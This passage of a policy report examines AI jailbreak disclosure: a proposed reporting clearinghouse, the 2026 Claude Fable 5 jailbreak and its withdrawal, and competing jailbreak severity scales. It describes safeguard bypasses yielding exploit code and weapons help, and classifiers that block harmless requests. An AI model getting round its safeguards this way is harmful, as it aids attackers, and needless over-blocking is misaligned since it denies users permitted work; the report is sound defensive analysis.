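FLARE-AI could have sent Barton-Cooper's findings to the right address at xAI and to other developers, but none of them would have had to reply or act on the findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the system a concrete first step towards an independent clearinghouse with more authority.

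The proposed clearinghouse would check each finder's identity and grade reports against a standard that all the leading developers had helped write. Outside specialists would confirm whether apparently dangerous answers were accurate. The clearinghouse would tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a developer-funded bounty, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each company took to fix them.

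| | FLARE-AI | 2025 coordination centre (proposed) | 2026 clearinghouse (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone, even anonymously | Users and outside researchers | People who pass an identity check |
| Severity | Finder gives an estimate | Centre sorts reports | Clearinghouse grades reports under a common standard |
| Who is told | Finder chooses | Centre informs affected organisations | Clearinghouse informs affected developers and governments |
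| Embargo | Finder states a plan | Centre sets a period for sensitive flaws | Clearinghouse sets a period |
| Payment | None | Developers run their own bounties | Developers fund a shared bounty |

Independent grading would most improve the present bounties. It has some precedent in a 2024 red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants submitted reports with statistical evidence and an independent panel settled disputes about them. A permanent clearinghouse would need a grading scale that companies accept. The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on a draft scale for cyberattacks until 21 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

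A shared bounty would also let someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several models receive a single payment reflecting the total danger, without having to qualify for each company's programme. But the clearinghouse would depend on money from the companies it was grading. A developer that disliked its published record could threaten to leave, so the companies would need to commit funding for several years at a time.

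An identity check would make sense before paying someone for a jailbreak related to biological weapons, and it would discourage criminals from using the clearinghouse to test which attacks were already known. But it would also exclude people who stay anonymous because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports, so the clearinghouse could take those reports from it and check identity only when someone wants payment or access to confidential information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still have finders accept an NDA, though one much narrower than those in the current bounties.

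### Holding many unfixed jailbreaks in one place

A body that receives everyone's jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing reports centrally. Reporters can complete and download a report without leaving a copy on the server, then decide who to send it to. But the paper also describes connections that would let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk. This would require someone to store the reports, and the team will need to decide who does so and for how long.

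Jailbreak reports can leak even without a central store, because every recipient has a copy. If a reporter sends a working jailbreak to 12 organisations, the one with the weakest security can expose it. Project Zero has had shared reports leak, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. One well-protected store could be safer than a dozen ordinary inboxes, but a break-in there would expose far more.

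A stolen jailbreak could also stay useful for longer than a stolen software flaw, because developers may never fully fix the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to host shared sets of jailbreaks for training classifiers, which would make its collection especially useful to a thief. Those sets could also be one of the clearinghouse's main benefits, particularly for developers that cannot afford large red teams.

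The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by storing prompts separately from the harmful answers and deleting the answers once specialists had graded them. It could also send most recipients only a general description. FLARE-AI's designers plan a similar division, giving developers full technical details and incident databases only public information. Governments are a harder case because officials need to know about serious failures, but an intelligence agency with a working prompt might rather use it than see it fixed.

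US lawmakers may have to settle some of these questions. Carnegie Mellon says recent federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and El Destape describes a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set rules for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database. If that database contained only descriptions, dates and repair status, the public could compare developers, and anyone who stole it would find little to use. Working prompts would be more useful to developers, but they could stay in a separate store open to far fewer people.

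## A jailbreak report that took a model offline: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The US Commerce Department responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers for more than two weeks. The US government had never before limited the release of a leading AI model.

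### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers to block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. It set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

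That week, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic denied that the posted examples proved this, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

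This looks less accidental in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), which cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying the company was answering a government request for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on potential security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

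By Friday morning the matter had reached the White House chief of staff. An official told Cai and Haslett that the government had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and believed it had proof. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. In three calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak, but he did not persuade the officials.

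Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

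### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on X that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had then acted reluctantly.

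A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. The same article, *They screwed us* (2026), quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's first position was that there was no real issue and it would do nothing. Both sides may be describing the same calls. A company that considers a finding trivial has little reason to offer an urgent repair, and worried officials can take that as a refusal.

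The officials had a reasonable argument for treating Fable 5 differently from other models. Anthropic had said models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. If outsiders could get past those safeguards within two days, officials could not be sure the next bypass would be equally minor. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

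The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. Anthropic then cut off the company's access. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that suspicions of Chinese access contributed to the June decision, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised the subject in its talks about the jailbreak. The Washington Post also reported that officials were considering action before Amazon's report. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The Post disclosed his ownership, but its account makes Amazon's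 report look less decisive.

Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because the rules did not require them to.

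### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

Anthropic published further evidence on 30 June, reporting that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of these vulnerabilities. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

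This is the right comparison for measuring uplift. But Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and reported the results while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its best model was off the market. Its statement of 12 June had not mentioned the exploit code. The tests also covered only the results in Amazon's report, and Amazon's researchers had used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Such tests provide little evidence about whether the same technique would help someone find unknown flaws in well-tested software, the ability that made Mythos worrying.

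Some outside experts supported Anthropic's assessment. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty expert to whom the company had shown the report, wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had done what defenders need it to do every day, and that removing this ability would make it worse at defence. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that the information was far from dangerous, according to GeekWire.

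More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows how much they thought defenders would lose, but it is weaker evidence about the finding itself, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report.

### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious but worked with the government on a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a different jailbreak might get past the classifier more often.

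The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some false alarms are unavoidable because programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, just as attackers have to find it before they can exploit it. Fable 5 users whose requests are blocked get a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8, so they lose quality and time but still get some help. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate. If the filter wrongly blocked an extra 1% of requests, a programmer who sent 200 a day would have about two more blocked each day.

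Anthropic's own tests suggest that the filter added little security, because an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. It also interrupted Fable 5's honest users. Its main benefit was probably that it helped to end the ban. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hold back defenders while their adversaries keep working.

According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI, the government centre that tested ChatGPT Agent, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. When lawmakers asked Kessler who had analysed the risk, he named CAISI. But the praise comes from Anthropic's summary, which includes no test results, and even the strongest available safeguards may be too weak for a very capable model.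 If CAISI published its assessment, outsiders could judge whether the evidence justified a shutdown.

### The terms of the model's return

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

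Anthropic made more detailed promises in public. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the appropriate government officials, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently. A new team will watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic will start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It also opened its unpaid reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

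Constant monitoring should help a report reach the right staff before its finder looks for another way to get attention. The promise to notify the government is vaguer, since it has no deadline and "significant" will mean little until the company has a settled scale. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it will tell finders that it has passed on their reports, or whether it will give officials the finders' names and prompts. Researchers may want to know this before they report anything, especially if they live abroad or broke the terms of service during their tests.

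### What a report can now cost

Amazon told the developer about the jailbreak, as the first rule of coordinated disclosure requires. But government officials heard about it two days after the model's release, and the developer had no agreed period in which to fix it. Reporting a flaw to the government can now cut off users' access to a product, whereas publishing the flaw leaves the product on sale.

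This gives some finders much more influence than others. Barton-Cooper reported to xAI a universal jailbreak that helped with a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Amazon's narrower finding led to a model going offline within about a day of Jassy's call to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Few independent researchers have that kind of access, and the difference in response had little to do with how dangerous the two jailbreaks were.

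A finder may also set off a much larger reaction than they intended. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, and it is unclear whether he expected export controls on one company. Some researchers may now hesitate to report a minor flaw in a tool their colleagues depend on. Others may go to officials first because a developer has ignored them.

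Rivals also have a new reason to look for jailbreaks, since customers need a replacement when a competitor's model is withdrawn. There is no evidence that Amazon acted for this reason, and it had a lot to lose, with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. A rival could also face the same treatment. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Before withdrawing a model, officials should ask who gains from the report and run the same test on competing models. Anthropic's comparison was not technically difficult, and CAISI could have made its own.

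Dismissing a report has become riskier for developers. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Developers may therefore respond to reports faster and warn officials before someone else does. They could also protect themselves in less useful ways, by blocking more harmless requests or discouraging outside tests. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models.

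The bureau's legal power to act as it did remains doubtful. Export-control experts told Reuters that customers use these models remotely and that the regulations do not cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Four House members, two from each party, asked the department for its legal authority, its technical evaluation and its criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Warner wants Congress to set rules for testing and approving leading models. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

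Any such law would need careful wording to avoid obstructing the reports it depends on. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list, defined so broadly that the controls also covered vulnerability disclosure. She and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

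## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is: three rating systems

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, and they had no shared scale for measuring it. Three scales are now available, and the same jailbreak can rank near the top of one and at the bottom of another. 0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, uses a formula that counts the models and subjects a jailbreak works on. Anthropic's draft scale of July 2026 and the Frontier Model Forum's framework of November 2026 start from what an attacker gains.

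### What a score decides

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?*, they use it to decide which flaws to deal with first, based on each flaw's impact and how easily attackers can exploit it. A jailbreak score would have more uses. It could help a developer decide how fast to act, help a researcher and a developer agree on an embargo, set the size of a bounty, and help a government decide whether to step in. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic concluded from the withdrawal of Fable 5 that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

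These decisions depend on different facts, so any single score is a compromise between them. A developer should hurry when a technique is already circulating, even if it gives attackers only modest help. A long embargo makes most sense when a technique is dangerous, little known and slow to block. A bounty should reflect the harm that the report helped to prevent. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model need to know what attackers could do with it that they could not do otherwise.

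### 0DIN's formula

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.30 RT + 0.30 FD)

Each term is a number from 0 to 1. BV, the "blast radius", is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and is 0 if nobody can adapt it to a new subject. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the answers, judged on detail, correctness and plausibility. 0DIN's own example works out like this:

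| Term | Test result | Value | Weight | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BV | 3 of 5 vendors | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| BM | 7 of 10 models | 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| RT | 2 of 3 subjects | 0.667 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| FD | Average quality of 80% | 0.8 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| JEF score | | | | 6.95 |

0DIN measures quality with five standard tests. Four concern illegal drugs or chemical and biological weapons, and software checks each answer for details that a usable answer would contain. The fifth measures how much of the first Harry Potter novel's opening chapter a model copies word for word. An answer must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty, or 80% on the Harry Potter test. The jailbreak must also work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because 0DIN found those companies' models too willing to break content rules. 0DIN also uses the score to standardise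 how it sorts and discloses findings, according to Thal (2026) in *JEF Framework Expansion*.

Anyone with the same test results can repeat the calculation, which is an advantage in a field where companies often grade reports in private. But the score depends heavily on which vendors and models the tester includes. In 0DIN's example, two vendors and three models resisted the jailbreak, and a tester who left them out would get 8.4 instead of 6.95. The score also changes when 0DIN adds subjects. If a jailbreak works on two of five subjects and fails on two new ones, its score drops by about a third of a point. Scores are therefore comparable only if everyone uses the same list of models and subjects on the same date.

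The weights also produce some odd rankings. A jailbreak that made every tested model recite the novel perfectly but did nothing else would score 7.0, if fidelity is counted only where the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that got perfect answers on every subject, including the weapons, but from only one of 31 models and one of five vendors, would score 6.55. Few people would want a developer to fix the first jailbreak before the second.

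This happens because JEF has no term for how much harm an answer could do, whether an attacker could have found the same information elsewhere, how often the jailbreak works, or how much skill it takes.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic built its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale around those missing questions, but only for cyberattacks. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
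|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level help that could have severe consequences | Little or nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth of capability gain | One technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on only a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | A single prompt works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

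Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak that gives an experienced hacker valuable help but works only for someone very good at handling language models would score high on gain and low on ease. Gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a model produces twenty possible attacks and only an expert can tell which one works, the attacker still has to supply the expertise, so the gain is smaller.

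The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. This rule keeps developers from treating every embarrassing answer as an emergency. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

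Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. They might raise it because the model has produced something alarming in its own right, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because nobody can block the jailbreak soon, or because it becomes much worse when combined with another one.

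Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in many Java programs. When the flaw became public in December 2021, the US standards institute NIST gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been severe. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

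The CVSS score is still 10 because it measures how dangerous the flaw is to a computer that still has it. CJS measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, so the two scores can differ without contradiction.

### The Frontier Model Forum's ratings

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It also covers only cyberattacks, and its four factors are close to Anthropic's. Kumari's *Explained* lists them as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The assessor rates each from 0 to 3. The first two describe how severe the consequences could be, and the other two how likely they are.

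The similarity is unsurprising, since Anthropic belongs to the Forum, as do Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which helped with Anthropic's draft. The two systems differ mainly in how they combine the ratings. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the result in the Forum's framework, so a large gain keeps it from falling too low and a small gain keeps it from rising too high. In Anthropic's draft, only a gain of zero overrides the other scores, so a jailbreak can make up for a small gain by being broad, easy to use and well known.

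The Forum's approach is better for deciding which jailbreaks are dangerous. A jailbreak that saves attackers a few minutes on work they could do anyway is not a critical threat, even if thousands of people know about it. But using capability gain as a ceiling makes the rating depend more on a judgement of that one factor, which is the hardest of the four to measure.

The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The framework may therefore change soon.

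### One jailbreak, three results

Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that works on 20 of 31 models, from four of five vendors. It gets answers on all five of 0DIN's subjects, with an average quality of 90%. It also gets help with many kinds of cyberattack, usually on the first try, but the help is only slightly better than what free tools provide. Someone has already posted the technique on a public forum.

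The jailbreak's JEF score is 10 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.645 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.9), or about 8.7. On Anthropic's scale, it scores low on capability gain but high on the other three axes, so its total could put it well above the bottom level. Under the Forum's framework, the small capability gain would limit the rating.

Now suppose the free tools improve until the jailbreak offers attackers nothing extra.

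| | JEF | Anthropic's CJS | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain over free tools | 8.7 | Lifted by three high scores | Held down by the small gain |
| No gain over free tools | 8.7 | CJS-0 | Held down further |

JEF does not depend on other tools, so it does not change when they do. It also counts a jailbreak's answers about drugs and weapons, which the cyber scales leave out. A developer who looked only at the CJS-0 might ignore a jailbreak that gave useful help with a nerve agent.

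The scales disagree in the other direction about a narrow but powerful jailbreak. An example would be one that lets a very skilled user get a single model to find software flaws that no other tool can find, and whose discoverer tells only the developer. None of 0DIN's five tests covers cyberattacks, so retargetability and fidelity would both be 0, and the JEF score would be about 0.5. Anthropic's scale would give it a high score for capability gain but low scores elsewhere, so the calculated level might be moderate until an assessor raised it. The Forum's floor would prevent a low rating from the start.

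JEF is nonetheless the only one of these scales that counts how many companies a jailbreak affects. Anthropic's "breadth" is the range of attacks a jailbreak helps with, so a technique that works on only one company's model can get the highest breadth score. Someone deciding how many companies to warn, or how long a shared embargo should last, also needs to know how many are affected. Reporting that number next to the severity level would be more useful than including it in the total, where it can hide how dangerous the answers are.

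### Developers grading their own models

A developer that scores its own model on one of these scales has reasons to choose a low score, since a high one could mean bad publicity, a larger bounty to pay, or a call from the government. Anthropic's rule against lowering the calculated level removes one way to understate the score. But an assessor can still give a low score for capability gain, and a zero there ends the assessment.

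That judgement gives the assessor a lot of discretion. The assessor has to choose which existing tools to compare with the jailbroken model, and how hard to work at getting good results from them. If those tools need a hint that the jailbroken model did not, the assessor also has to decide whether they have the same ability.

Anthropic wrote its draft just after arguing that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor because other public models could do the same things. On Anthropic's own evidence, its scale would probably rate that jailbreak CJS-0, which is a good reason for someone else to apply the rule. The rule still measures what officials ought to care about, which is how much extra help a jailbreak gives attackers. A shared scale might have improved the argument in June by making officials who thought the gain was large say what they were comparing it with.

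The Forum is not independent either. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it is an industry-supported non-profit that works closely with its six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies it evaluates will have the same credibility problem as one that software vendors maintain for their own products.

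Software companies do score their own flaws, but others can check the result. For example, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database published different scores for EchoLeak. Outsiders cannot rescore a jailbreak if its details are secret. Developers could instead let a government testing institute or another outside expert see the evidence in confidence and give a second score. They could also, without revealing the prompt, publish the score for each axis and the tools they used for comparison.

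### A baseline that moves

A score that compares a jailbreak with existing tools can go out of date as those tools improve, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. AI is improving quickly enough that this could happen within a few months, so every score should carry a date.

A falling score can be useful in disclosure. Once public tools offer the same help, an embargo on the technique prevents much less harm, so the researcher has a stronger case for publishing and the developer has less reason to keep a filter that blocks honest users. Anthropic follows this logic in its own rules. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial for the model to find and fix flaws that many of those models can find.

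The drawback is that the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers can get help there, so a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less to what they can already do. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) illustrates how uneven safeguards are. It reports a test of four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same search cost more than $14,200 and found none.

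Anthropic's draft counts "comparable publicly deployed resources" as part of the baseline. Scores would depend heavily on whether that includes a rival's model after someone has jailbroken it. If it does, Anthropic could give a low score to a jailbreak of its own model because a similar one works on Grok, xAI could do the same in reverse, and neither would have much reason to fix the problem quickly. Assessors should include in the baseline only what other models do with their safeguards working, and treat a jailbreak that works on several models as one larger problem.

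The emphasis on experts is also a problem. Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak helps people who already know how to carry out attacks, and not only novices. But novices far outnumber experts, and help that is trivial to an expert could let many more people attack poorly defended targets. Mitchell describes a broader test, in which a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. The final version should make clear how much weight novices get.

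### When publication raises the score

Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest once it is public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity level. The Forum's rating for ease of discovery would presumably rise too.

This describes the danger correctly, because more attackers can use a technique after they have read about it, and the developer has less time to act. But using the same score to set the bounty or the repair deadline creates bad incentives. A researcher who quietly reports a serious jailbreak might earn less and wait longer for a fix than one who posts it online. Developers could also leave a flaw open for months and then blame researchers for its severity.

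CVSS largely avoids this problem. Its base score describes lasting features of a flaw, and a separate, optional adjustment covers whether attack code is available. A jailbreak scale could work similarly, with one score for how serious the jailbreak is now and another for how serious it would be if the details became public. The second would be a fairer basis for a bounty. The gap between the two would also show how much an embargo protects people, and if there were no gap, there would be little reason to delay publication.

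Confidentiality is also a poor measure of discoverability when a jailbreak is easy to find, because attackers can discover a technique that its reporter has kept secret, as often happens with software flaws. FAR.AI's method suggests a better measure, which is how hard it is to find a working jailbreak using public techniques. On Grok, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks, and with expert guidance the figure was 385 of 500. When jailbreaks are that easy to find, one finder's promise of silence would offer very little protection.

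A high search cost is weaker evidence, because another method might succeed quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found none for that model. The cost figure is a useful check on a developer's claim that a jailbreak is hard to find only for the techniques the testers tried.

### What the cyber scales leave out

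Anthropic's draft accompanies classifiers that do not cover fraud without hacking, so the draft's scale may have no place for a jailbreak that gets chatbots to write convincing scam messages to elderly people. Biological and chemical weapons are a more serious omission. JEF covers them by checking an answer for expected details, but this does not show how much the answer would help someone make a weapon. The companies have still not published the full criteria for their biological bounties.

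The four axes would need some changes to work for biology. Breadth matters in cyberattacks partly because a technique that works on many tasks lets an attacker strike many targets. But complete help with a single biological weapon could be catastrophic, so a jailbreak should not lose many points for being narrow. Capability gain would also be harder to test. An assessor can run attack code against a test computer, but nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen that way, so experts would have to judge them.

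That is an argument for a separate scale, with more of the grading done confidentially. FAR.AI has shown that outsiders can measure at least part of the problem. It tested chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats as well as cyberattacks, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. This method would be a reasonable starting point for scoring breadth without publishing dangerous answers.

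### What two decades of CVSS suggest

Critics of CVSS accept that a common scale helps people discuss flaws, but say organisations were wrong to rely on the score to decide what to repair. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach the affected computer, and how much that computer matters to its owner.

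For years, US federal agencies had repair deadlines based mainly on CVSS scores. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that replaces this approach with a method that sorts flaws using a series of questions about their circumstances. Similarly, a high jailbreak score should start an investigation, not automatically trigger an export ban or a recall. A government that made "CJS-3" the legal threshold for withdrawing a model would repeat the mistake of relying too heavily on a score, with much larger consequences for users.

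Security teams also use forecasts of which flaws attackers will exploit in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that these forecasts can cover as much risk as a CVSS-based strategy with one-eighth of the repair work. They have limits, though. EchoLeak, for example, still had a high forecast long after its repair. No comparable public forecast exists for jailbreaks, and outsiders would struggle to make one because most of the evidence is in developers' usage records. Developers could help by reporting how many accounts had tried a technique before they blocked it.

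How serious a jailbreak is also depends on where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that can change live systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly says people should judge an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access, not by the technique alone. A model's developer usually cannot see all of this, so its customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most will not, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

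Resilient Cyber also warns that if every laboratory and regulator has its own scale, security staff will have to translate between them. It would prefer an established standards group to take charge, and suggests OWASP, which is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8. The article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project. Moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' control over it, but they would still have a say in how it rates their models.

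## Rules that testers set for themselves: Transluce and Pliny the Liberator

After judging how serious a jailbreak is, a tester still has to decide whom to warn and when to publish. Developers normally set rules for this in their disclosure programmes, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many developers have no official way to report a jailbreak. Many testers also work outside the programmes that exist. Testers without a programme to follow have to make their own rules. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco that evaluates AI systems, has published its rules. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for posting working jailbreaks openly, announced a new jailbreak in July 2026 but withheld it.

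### Transluce's two categories

In Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), dated 27 August, the lab divides the flaws it finds into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce requires a security vulnerability to be reproducible and meet three conditions. People must widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors must be able to use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Most such vulnerabilities are conventional, such as a way to read private data. Transluce also counts a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks and ways to get a model's help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

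Transluce generally tells the developer about these flaws first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will usually publish within 60 days of telling the developer. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw, and companies that host those systems.

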